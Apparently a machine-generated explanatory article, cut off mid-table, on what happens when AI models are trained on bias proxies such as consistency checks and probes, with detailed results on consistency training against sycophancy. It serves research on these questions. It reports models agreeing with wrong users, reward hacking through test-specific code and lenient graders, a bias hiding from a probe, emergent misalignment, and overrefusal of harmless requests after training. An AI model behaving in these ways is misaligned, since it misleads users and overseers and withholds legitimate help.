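# What happens to measures of AI bias when models are trained on them

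## What a bias proxy is and what training on it can do

A bias proxy is a quantity that stands in for an AI model's bias when nobody can check directly whether the model's answers are right. One example is how often a language model changes its answer after the user mentions an opinion. Another is the score that a small classifier computes from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Developers use these proxies to test models, and some also train on them, which means adjusting the model until the proxy improves. The proxy can then improve for several reasons, only one of which is that the model has become less biased.

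Here, "bias" means a systematic gap between the advice a model gives and the advice its principal would want if the principal had the same information as the model. The principal is the person or organisation that relies on the advice and can retrain the model. This definition doesn't require a motive, so a habit the model learned from its training data counts as much as a goal would.

### An adviser who knows more than the principal

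Economists have a standard model of this situation. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, described a sender with private information who sends a signal to a receiver. The receiver then takes an action that determines how well both of them do. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture suggests thinking of the sender as an adviser, for instance on tax policy, and of the receiver as a decision maker. In a common special case the adviser observes a true value θ, the receiver chooses an action a, and each payoff falls with the squared distance from what that party prefers:

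- receiver's payoff: −(a − θ)²
- adviser's payoff: −(a − θ − b)²

The receiver does best by matching the true value, θ, but the adviser would prefer the receiver to match θ + b, where b is the adviser's bias. If θ is 100 and b is 3, the adviser wants the receiver to act on 103.

Crawford and Sobel showed that, in equilibrium, such an adviser divides the possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. The reports become more informative as the two parties' preferences grow closer. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, when the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the adviser can distinguish at most seven intervals if b is 0.01 and at most two if b is 0.12.

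They also had eight language models play the adviser and told each one its payoff rule and its b. The models mostly ignored the strategic logic and reported the true value plus b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Such a regular exaggeration doesn't help the adviser, because a receiver with a record of past reports and the matching true values can fit a line through them and subtract the shift to recover the true value.

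That remedy needs cases in which the receiver knows the truth, because b cannot be worked out from the reports alone. A principal who hears "103" cannot tell a truth of 100 with a bias of 3 from a truth of 103 with no bias. More advice does not help, because the average of a thousand reports is the average truth plus b, and the principal knows neither term. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes Sobel and Crawford's approach as one in which the adviser's information is unverifiable and lying has no direct cost. A principal who consults a language model is worse off than the receiver in that approach, who at least knows the adviser's preferences and can allow for them.

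A developer can measure b on questions with known answers. But advice is most valuable on questions whose answers the principal doesn't know, and the bias may be different on those. For example, a forecast about 2028 can't be checked until 2028.

### Consistency checks, invariance tests and probes

When the right answers are unknown, a tester can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general method. The tester chooses questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, puts them all to the model, and checks whether its answers are related in that way. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

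Models fail such checks often enough for the checks to be useful. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, for the probability that it would not. In 10.9% of the pairs, the two probabilities added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. In a test of bail decisions, there were 78 cases out of 1,560 in which GPT-3.5-turbo denied a suspect bail but approved it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. When two answers conflict in these ways, at least one must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

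Passing a check proves far less than failing one, because a check can only catch biases that break the relation it tests. A forecaster that adds 0.1 to every probability will fail the negation check, because its probabilities for an event and its opposite now sum to 1.2. A forecaster that adds 0.1 to one party's chances of winning an election and takes 0.1 from the other parties' combined chances will pass, even though its forecasts are just as far off.

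An invariance test, the simplest consistency check, requires the answer to stay the same when the tester changes a detail that should not matter. Fluri and colleagues gave rotated and mirrored positions to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human, and found positions where its estimate of the winning chances changed by up to 69%. With language models, testers often compare answers to a clean prompt, which contains only the question, and a cued prompt, which adds a cue. A cue is text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it, such as "I think the answer is B". A model that switches to B because the user favours B shows sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user's stated view whether or not it is right.

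An invariance test measures how much a model's answer depends on the one detail that the tester changed. It cannot detect an error that all versions of the answer share. Fluri and colleagues point out that most measures of fairness have the same limitation, because they compare a model's predictions across people or groups, mostly without checking whether the predictions are correct. The result also depends heavily on which detail the tester changes. In a test on human rights cases, the researchers paraphrased one randomly chosen fact, and the classifier's verdict flipped only where it had been almost evenly split between the two outcomes. When they instead paraphrased the fact to which the classifier gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped. The tester also has to be right that the detail is irrelevant, because a good adviser should respond to a detail that carries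 real evidence.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as toxicity or deception, from the model's activations while it processes that text. To build one, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples, records the activations and fits a classifier to them, often just a weighted sum. A probe can detect information that never reaches the model's answer, which comparing answers cannot do. However, the probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples, which may be their topic or tone rather than the property itself. A low score on a new text may mean that the property is absent, or that the model now represents it in a way that the probe's weights miss.

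Researchers usually report a probe's quality as its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a toxicity probe gives two toxic texts scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless texts 0.7 and 0.2. The toxic text scores higher in three of the four pairs of toxic and harmless texts, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. An AUC applies only to the texts and model used to compute it, so it may no longer hold after further training changes the model.

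### How training uses a proxy

Fine-tuning continues training a model after its main training, using a smaller set of examples that each pair a prompt with a target response. It adjusts the model's weights to make the target responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

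A developer can train on a bias proxy by choosing fine-tuning targets that make the answers to two prompts agree, or by subtracting a probe's score from the reward. Consistency training means training a model to behave similarly across related inputs, usually with the model's own outputs or activations as the target. It is attractive because nobody has to supply correct answers.

Reinforcement learning usually comes with a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write the objective as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. That divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new model makes each response than the reference did. The best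 possible model under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / β).

One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The penalty therefore limits how far the model moves, but it is the same for a change that removes a bias as for an equally large change that only improves the score on the bias measure.

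### Goodhart's law

The general worry about training on a measure is known as Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, first published in 1975, Goodhart (1984) examined Britain's troubled experience with the monetary policy it adopted in 1971. He remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

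A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, describes an example of the effect. Andersen (1985) compared several measures of the money supply across developed countries and found that, in each country, the measure that policy targeted related to the wider economy differently from the measures it didn't target.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that are often grouped together under Goodhart's law. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its error. Pushing a measure to extreme values can create conditions where it no longer tracks the goal. Acting on the measure can break its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering them. An agent with other goals can also exploit the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a language-model example of the third mechanism. If long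 answers tend to be good only because informative answers run long, selecting for length produces longer answers but not better ones. Training a model to agree with itself can fail in the same way, because its answers can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

How much harm comes from optimising a proxy depends on how common extreme errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. For example, if the goal and the error are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, a case that measures 4 has an expected true value of 2, which is still well above average. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the relation can reverse among the top scores, where a higher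 score then goes with a worse result. Optimising a proxy can therefore cause a collapse in the true goal, but it does not necessarily do so.

Some reward functions for language models are examples of proxies that fail under training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward correlates with real quality early in training, but the correlation breaks down when strong optimisation pushes the model toward outputs unlike those the evaluator was trained on. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model was trained on a reward for surface features such as length, citations and legalese. Over the second half of training, that reward averaged 1.02 while the true reward averaged 0.03, and the correlation between the two stayed near zero.

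The most direct evidence on consistency comes from Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Among the forecasters they tested, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. So they built a forecaster that removed inconsistencies from its own answers. It did better on the checks they had optimised for, but not on the other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate. The method changed the model's outputs but not its weights, so it is similar to training on the proxy but not the same.

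### A worked example

A small adviser shows how a perfect reading can come about. Let the advice be

a = truth + b + c·z

where z is an irrelevant cue that is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Take b = 3, the constant part of the bias, and c = 4, the pull of the cue. The principal does not know the truth but can ask the same question under both cues. The answers are truth + 7 and truth − 1, so the gap between them is 8. The mean squared error, the average squared distance between advice and truth, is (49 + 1)/2 = 25. It splits into b² + c² = 9 + 16. The invariance test measures only the 16.

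Now train the adviser to close the gap. The training needs some target, and the test does not say which.

| Adviser | Advice | Gap between cued answers | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | truth + 3 + 4z | 8 | 25 |
| Trained toward the answer without the cue (z = 0) | truth + 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Trained toward the answer at z = +1 | truth + 7 | 0 | 49 |
| Trained toward the answer at z = −1 | truth − 1 | 0 | 1 |

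All three trained advisers have a perfect score. Yet one has almost twice the mean squared error of the untrained adviser, and the best is accurate only because the pull of the cue happened to offset most of the constant bias. Any adviser whose advice is truth + k has a gap of 0 and a squared error of k², however large k is.

The answer without the cue is the sensible target. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) uses it for the model's responses, and activation consistency training (ACT) uses it for the model's activations. In the example, training toward it removes the whole effect of the cue but leaves the constant 3 unchanged.

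### What can happen to the bias

The second row of the table shows the good outcome, in which the bias falls. The third row shows a model that has become consistently biased. It gives the same answer under either cue, and that answer is further from the truth than before. This also happens outside arithmetic. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency training methods to models with deliberately implanted faults, and sycophancy generally grew.

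Training can also move the bias to somewhere the proxy does not measure. If the adviser has a second cue w, also +1 or −1 with equal chance, and training shifts its dependence from z to w, the advice becomes truth + 3 + 4w. The gap on z is then 0, but the error is still 25. If the behaviour stays the same and only the proxy's reading falls, the change is called obfuscation. This can happen with a probe when the model comes to represent the same property differently.

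Lamparth and colleagues produced a shift of this kind with a penalty on length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on a learned reward minus a penalty for each token, or word piece. As they raised the penalty, the mean response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also predicted whether it was right less well, with AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Runs without the penalty showed none of these changes, so the penalty caused them. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the training had worked.

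Training can also remove useful information along with the bias. Suppose z is slightly relevant, and the truth is 2 higher when z = +1 and 2 lower when z = −1. An adviser that adjusts for z by exactly these amounts has a gap of 4 between its two answers, as it should, and an error of 9, all from the constant bias. An adviser that ignores z has a gap of 0, so it scores better on the test, but its error is larger, at 9 + 4 = 13.

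Lamparth and colleagues call this outcome overcorrection and note that features such as length often carry some information about quality. They retested a published method for removing length bias from reward models. It cut the average correlation between reward and length across a whole benchmark from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models all ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of them this new bias was larger than the original length bias. Some of the retested corrections made results worse. The retest did not track other features, so it is unclear whether those corrections had lost information or moved the bias elsewhere.

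Lamparth and colleagues also prove that the ambiguity can remain after any amount of testing on fixed data. They hold the reward, the correction and the audit data constant and vary only the reference model. The audit results are identical in every case, even for an auditor who knows the true reward of each response in the data, but the trained models differ. One is a clean success, one is a success with a side effect, one has swapped one bias for another, and one has overcorrected. The proof uses a simple mathematical setting and shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. But they arise for a general reason, which is that an audit on fixed data describes existing responses, whereas a trained model produces new ones.

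Measurements on the trained model's own responses distinguish these outcomes if they cover both the true reward and the other features the bias might move to. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none reports all of this evidence. For a principal who cannot check the answers, the true reward is harder to measure than the other features, since its absence was the reason for using a proxy.

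## Training a model to answer the same with and without a misleading cue

Researchers have tested BCT and ACT mainly against sycophancy, usually with a user who suggests a wrong answer. In those tests, the trained models mostly agreed with the user less often. Later tests included users who suggested the right answer, and the trained models' agreement with them fell by about the same amount.

### How BCT and ACT work

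Suppose the clean prompt is "Which planet is closest to the sun? (A) Venus (B) Mercury", and the cued prompt is the same question with "I think the answer is A" in front of it. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced BCT, which uses such a pair in three steps:

1. The developer gives the model the clean prompt and records its response, for example "B".
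2. The developer attaches that response to the cued prompt.
3. Fine-tuning on many of these examples makes the recorded responses more probable when the cue is present.

The loss, which is the quantity that fine-tuning reduces, is the usual one for language models:

BCT loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | cued prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the recorded response, and p is the probability the model being trained gives each one. If the response is the single token "B" and the cue has lowered its probability to 0.3, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. The loss doesn't depend on whether Mercury is the right answer, so if the model had said "A" on the clean prompt, BCT would have trained it to say "A" whatever the user suggested.

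Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced ACT, which compares activations instead of responses. At each token position, every layer of the model produces a vector of numbers. ACT reduces the squared distance between the vectors on the two prompts:

ACT loss = average over layers l and positions t of ‖hₗₜ(cued prompt) − h⁰ₗₜ(clean prompt)‖²

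The target h⁰ comes from the model as it was before training and stays fixed. If a vector had only two numbers, (1.0, 0.5) on the cued prompt and (0.6, 0.2) on the clean one, it would add 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25 to the sum that the loss averages.

The average covers only the longest ending that the two prompts share. In the example, this is the whole question, because the cue comes first. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the word "Mercury" can depend on the cue before it, and ACT trains the model to remove that dependence. If the cue came last, the average would include only the few tokens after it. Irpan and colleagues first tried to match activations at every position, but training became unstable.

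They also used activation patching to check whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on the clean prompt and stored its activations. Then they ran it on the cued prompt and overwrote its activations with the stored ones at every layer and prompt token. This imitates a model whose activations on the two prompts match perfectly. The patched model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching a single middle layer raised the rate to only 65%, so the cue must also affect the answer by routes that bypass any one layer.

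### Results with misleading cues

Chua and colleagues developed BCT because of a problem with chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. A cue can change this text as well as the answer, so that the text supports the user's choice without mentioning the user. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 examples with one type of cue, a user suggesting an answer, worded in 64 ways. They picked the suggested option at random, so the user was sometimes right. For comparison, they trained a self-training control on its own answers to prompts without cues.

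The measure is how much more often the model gives a particular wrong answer when the prompt contains a cue toward it than when it doesn't. The table shows this difference in percentage points on question sets that were not in the training data.

| Cue | Before training | Self-training control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
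| Solved example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares next to the answers in solved examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Outcome of a bet, when the question is whether it was wise | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two responses that the model compares | 51 | 48 | 49 |
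| Average without the trained cue | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the effect of the other eight cues by an average of 37%. The control training reduced the effect of those eight by 12%, so about a third of the transfer came from extra fine-tuning on the model's own answers. BCT had almost no effect on the bias from the order of the responses. Chua and colleagues suspect this is because the prompt contains no biasing text that the model could learn to ignore. There is also no clean prompt to train toward, since two responses always come in some order.

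Accuracy on clean prompts went from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as in the control. An improvement would have been surprising, because BCT trains the model toward its own answers to clean prompts, including its mistakes. The model kept its other errors, as did the adviser trained toward the answer without the cue.

The trained model also didn't become more consistent in general. Chua and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each question and measured how much the answers varied across them. The variation was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after, where 0 means the same answer every time and 1 bit corresponds to an even split between two answers. On tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. This was an early sign that BCT can make a model ignore text it should use.

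Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT on five models using MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested. The second is its accuracy on the same kind of question without a suggestion.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
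|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

On the four Gemma models, both methods raised the first number by roughly 10 to 15 points, mostly without reducing accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by far the strongest of the five models, had less room to improve. BCT raised its number by 3.2 points. ACT raised it by 0.7, within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT reached 64%, well below the 86% that patching had reached.

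Training a model on its own answers protects its abilities. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%.

They warned that a model trained to ignore irrelevant text might come to ignore too much. This happened in another of their experiments, where they used BCT to make Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse disguised harmful requests as firmly as plain ones. Afterwards it answered only 73.1% of 105 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from 98.1%. Even with so few requests, the drop is too large to be noise.

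### Right cues lose their influence too

The user was wrong in all these sycophancy tests, so a model can do well on them either by distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones or by ignoring all suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) set out to distinguish these two behaviors in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*.

They trained two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the same 1,213 questions with four methods. These were BCT, ACT, attention consistency training (AttCT), which matches how strongly the model's attention heads draw on each part of the question, and RMCT, which matches only how often the model gives the cued letter. Every training cue was a suggested answer placed before the question, and 239 of the 1,213 suggestions were right. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

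The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment. Of the 27 they scored, 14 held. They kept the predictions in their own file, so nobody else can confirm the dates, but they do report the predictions that failed.

Harmful-cue following is how often a wrong suggestion makes the model give the suggested answer, measured on questions it gets right without a cue. Helpful-cue following is how often a correct suggestion makes the model answer correctly, measured on questions it gets wrong without a cue. Good training would reduce harmful-cue following while preserving most helpful-cue following. Gupta and colleagues count a method as selective if the helpful rate falls by at most half as much as the harmful rate.

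All four methods reduced harmful-cue following on the trained cue, from 0.49 to between 0.09 and 0.26 on Gemma and from 0.56 to between 0.04 and 0.35 on Llama. RMCT had the lowest rate on both models.

All four methods lowered helpful-cue following more than harmful-cue following on both models. On Gemma, averaged over several wordings and positions of the cue, BCT lowered helpful-cue following by 0.384 and harmful-cue following by 0.304, a helpful-to-harmful ratio of 1.26. This ratio ranged from 1.10 to 1.32 across the four methods on Gemma, and from 1.24 to 1.36 for the three methods other than BCT on Llama. BCT's ratio on Llama was 3.55 because it lowered harmful-cue following by only 0.041.

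Ratios above 1 somewhat overstate the difference, because the original models followed right suggestions more often than wrong ones, so the rate of following right suggestions could fall further. If Llama BCT is again left out, the two kinds of cue lost about the same share of their influence, with the ratio of those shares ranging from 0.84 to 1.06. These comparisons were exploratory. The researchers had predicted only that every method would lower helpful-cue following in every training run, and they all did, on both models.

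For a cleaner comparison on the same questions, Gupta and colleagues took those that the model got wrong both before and after training, and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. When the cue came before the options, the original Gemma followed the right suggestion 62% of the time and the wrong one 57% of the time. After BCT, those rates fell to 6% and 5%. So even before training, whether the model followed a suggestion depended little on whether the suggestion was right. BCT made the model defer to the user far less, which also removed most of the benefit of deferring when the user was right.

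Whether that makes the model's advice better depends on how often users are right. On Gemma, which got about 45% of the test questions right without a cue, a rough estimate for BCT is

- gain from resisting wrong suggestions: 0.45 × 0.304 × (1 − r)
- loss from resisting right suggestions: 0.55 × 0.384 × r

where r is the chance that the user is right, which for simplicity is the same on every question. The two are equal when r is about 0.4. With users who are right more often than that, BCT makes the model's answers worse. The same calculation for RMCT on Llama puts the limit at about 0.5. A standard sycophancy test sets r to 0, which is the value most favourable to the training.

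An experiment on larger models offers some support. Gupta and colleagues cite Tang and Khanna (2026), who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models toward a target equivalent to BCT's. Those models also agreed less with users who suggested the right answer.

### Why ignoring every cue is the best solution

The lack of selectivity follows from the loss functions. In BCT, the target response is one the model gave without the cue, so the cue contains no information about the target. If the model answers B 70% of the time and A 30% of the time on the clean prompt, the average BCT loss on the cued prompt is lowest when the model answers in the same proportions, whichever letter the user suggests, right or wrong. The loss is zero in ACT when the activations are the same with and without the cue, and in AttCT when the attention patterns are. RMCT makes no further correction once the model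 gives the cued letter equally often on both prompts.

Including correct suggestions in the training data doesn't help, because the model is still trained to give its own clean answer. Of the 239 training questions with a correct suggestion, Gemma's clean answer contradicted the user on 144 and Llama's on 114. On those questions, BCT trained the model to keep its wrong answer even though the user had suggested the right one. The adviser who ignored a slightly relevant cue overcorrected in the same way.

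### Cues in other places and of other kinds

The training cue always came first. Gupta and colleagues then put suggestions before the question, just before the answer options, just after them, and at the end of the prompt. The table shows the percentage of harmful-cue following that each method removed at each position.

| Model and method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
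|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

ACT removed over 90% of the model's sycophancy when the cue stayed where it was in training, but less than 10% when the user's opinion came at the end. BCT made Llama more sycophantic when the cue was in that position. Only RMCT on Llama worked well in all four cue positions.

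Late cues are stronger to begin with, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the pattern. When Gupta and colleagues compared only early and late cues of similar initial strength, ACT on Llama still removed 82% of harmful-cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. New wordings made little difference as long as the cue came early, so position seems to matter more than phrasing.

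An average across cue types can hide a fall in one bias and a rise in another. On five cue types it wasn't trained on, Llama BCT had the same average harmful-cue following as the original model, 0.42. But it had become less likely to repeat an earlier wrong answer that the researchers had inserted into the conversation (0.75 to 0.58) and much more likely to accept an argument for a wrong option (0.51 to 0.74). Gemma BCT also became more susceptible to such arguments, although its average improved.

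In the original AttCT experiments, the "held-out" questions were new, but their cues used the same wordings as in training. The near-zero sycophancy rate on those questions therefore did not measure transfer to new types of cue, which was only partial in the comparison by Gupta and colleagues.

### A preference for one letter

Much of Gemma RMCT's reduction in following harmful cues placed after the options was an artefact, because after training the model answered D on 54% of questions without a cue. The reduction was larger than any other method's, which is why this model seems to be the exception among the Gemma models.

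A model that answers D to every question gets a perfect score on harmful-cue following. The measure uses only questions the model gets right, which here are those whose answer is D, so the misleading suggestion is always A, B or C and the model never follows it. The model is also perfectly consistent. Some early RMCT runs on Gemma, at higher learning rates, did collapse to a constant answer, and Gupta and colleagues had to exclude them with a separate rule.

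A weaker preference for D also makes the model look resistant to the cue, but less so. Across three training runs, the model answered D on 62%, 53% and 42% of questions in the position test, and its following of harmful cues placed just after the options fell by 65%, 54% and 43% respectively.

To remove this advantage, Gupta and colleagues used a stricter count. They counted every wrong answer after a misleading suggestion as following it, and excluded questions whose right answer is the model's favourite letter. The model that always answers D would get every remaining question wrong, so it could no longer look resistant. By this count, Gemma RMCT removed 18% of harmful-cue following when the cue came just after the options, down from 54%, and 10% when it came at the end of the prompt, down from 38%. BCT removed 36% and 14%. Llama RMCT, which has no strong favourite letter, kept most of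 its effect, at 63% and 51%.

Accuracy on clean prompts barely changed, from 0.454 in the original Gemma to 0.458 after RMCT, so it would not have revealed the problem. A developer would have had to look at how often the model gave each letter, which neither the consistency measure nor the accuracy score captures.

Training can also change the format of a model's answers, which can cause a test to record them incorrectly. Gupta and colleagues at first took the most probable letter at the start of the response as the model's answer. But Llama often writes "(B)", and their method missed tokens that combine the bracket with the letter. The recorded answer differed from what the model wrote on 6.9% of prompts before training and 19.7% after BCT. This change in format made BCT appear to have increased sycophancy on untrained cues.

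### The path from cue to answer remains

The same researchers had previously found a few attention heads in each model through which a cue affects the answer. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Some of these heads pick up the cued letter, and others pass its effect on to the answer. The group already exists after the model's first stage of training on large amounts of text.

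Gupta and colleagues used patching to test whether consistency training had removed this path. If it had, the errors that cues still caused would have to arise some other way. On questions where the trained model still followed a wrong suggestion, they replaced the activations of just these heads, at the position where the model answers, with their values from the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, depending on model and method, compared with 82% on Gemma and 65% on Llama in the original models. Patching random heads in the same layers never corrected more than about 12%.

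The heads therefore still work, and training mostly affects what reaches them. The researchers copied attention weights from the trained model into the original one, a few layers at a time. Copying either of two blocks of layers before these heads reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement from ACT and AttCT, while copying layers after them reproduced at most 8%. For Llama trained with BCT, however, copying the later layers reproduced a quarter of the improvement. RMCT also changes other weights, so this test can't locate its effect.

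Irpan and colleagues had concluded that BCT and ACT work differently inside the model, because BCT increased the distance between the activations that ACT is designed to match. This is compatible with the later result, since the two methods may weaken the signal through the same heads in different ways.

An intact path might make the training easy to undo. Gupta and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each trained model on ordinary instructions, and harmful-cue following rose, for example from 0.24 to 0.43 after ACT on Llama. The same fine-tuning also raised it in the original Llama, from 0.56 to 0.70. After subtracting this general increase, the loss of benefit was not clearly different from zero for any method.

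### Can different training data make the model selective?

Since the targets ignore whether the cue is right, the obvious remedy is to change them. Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of BCT. One shifted the targets toward the user's suggestion, as a reasoner would if they believed the user had some fixed probability of being right. The other used the known answers to keep the model's own answer when it was right, correct it when only the user was right, and drop all other examples. Both versions mostly made the models less likely to follow both helpful and harmful cues. On Gemma, the version with known answers lowered helpful-cue following by 0.243 and harmful-cue following by 0.229.

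Varying the cue's position during training made BCT more effective on cues at the end of the prompt. For those cues, the share of harmful-cue following that BCT removed rose from 18% to 93% on Gemma and from −21% (an increase in following) to 55% on Llama. On Llama, however, varying the position halved BCT's effect on cues that came first. Right suggestions again lost more influence than wrong ones, so the model now disregarded users' suggestions at more positions in the prompt.

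The self-training control fine-tunes a model on its own clean answers, with no cue anywhere in the data. On Gemma, it achieved about two thirds of BCT's reduction in sycophancy on the trained cue, so much of that model's apparent learning to resist a cue doesn't require training on one. On Llama, it made the model slightly more sycophantic.

These results come from two small models that answer with a single letter, while BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason first. The methods also differed in how many weights they changed and how long they trained, so their ranking is uncertain. The argument about the loss functions doesn't depend on model size, though, and it suggests that selectivity has to come from something other than consistency. Gupta and colleagues point to a method by Wang and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers when suggestions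 were right half the time. Their models continued to do well when the suggestion was right. However, that method needs questions with known answers, which consistency training was meant to do without.

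## Consistency training on models that were already biased

BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy in an ordinary model because their targets come from clean prompts, which contain no opinion to agree with. Africa and Mani, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested consistency training on models that already had a serious fault. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of its research agenda, lists consistency training as a way to align models without human labels.

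### Four implanted faults

Africa and Mani worked with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a known fault to study it. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on examples of one of four faults at a time. They used five random seeds for each of the five smaller models and one for each of two versions of Llama-3.1-70B, which produced 5 × 5 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 108 faulty models.

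The percentages below show how often each fault appeared, on average, after this first round of training.

- **Sycophancy (77.6%).** The models saw about 20 examples in which a user gives the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. In the test the user's answer is wrong, and the fault is agreeing with it.
- **Reward hacking (76.1%).** This means scoring well on a stated measure without doing the task. The models learned tricks such as writing code that handles only the known test cases, or choosing the most lenient grader.
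- **Emergent misalignment (18.0%).** This is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the subject of the training data. The models learned to give risky financial advice, and the test asks 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
- **Spurious correlation (40.3%).** In the training data, restaurant reviews that mention ambiance are positive and the others are negative. The test uses 4,279 reviews that break this pattern.

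These faults are easy to measure, but they may not resemble faults that arise in ordinary training. A fault trained into a model with 20 examples may also be easy to remove, so almost any further fine-tuning might reduce it. Africa and Mani acknowledge that it is still an open question how well such models represent naturally biased ones.

### Seven methods and three phases

In the first phase, the researchers implant the fault in the model. In the second, the faulty model produces target answers for new prompts. In the third, the researchers fine-tune the model on those answers. They then compare how often the fault appears before and after this fine-tuning. BCT and ACT skip the second phase and train directly on pairs of prompts.

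| Method | Training target |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The one of three sampled answers with the highest average log-probability per token |
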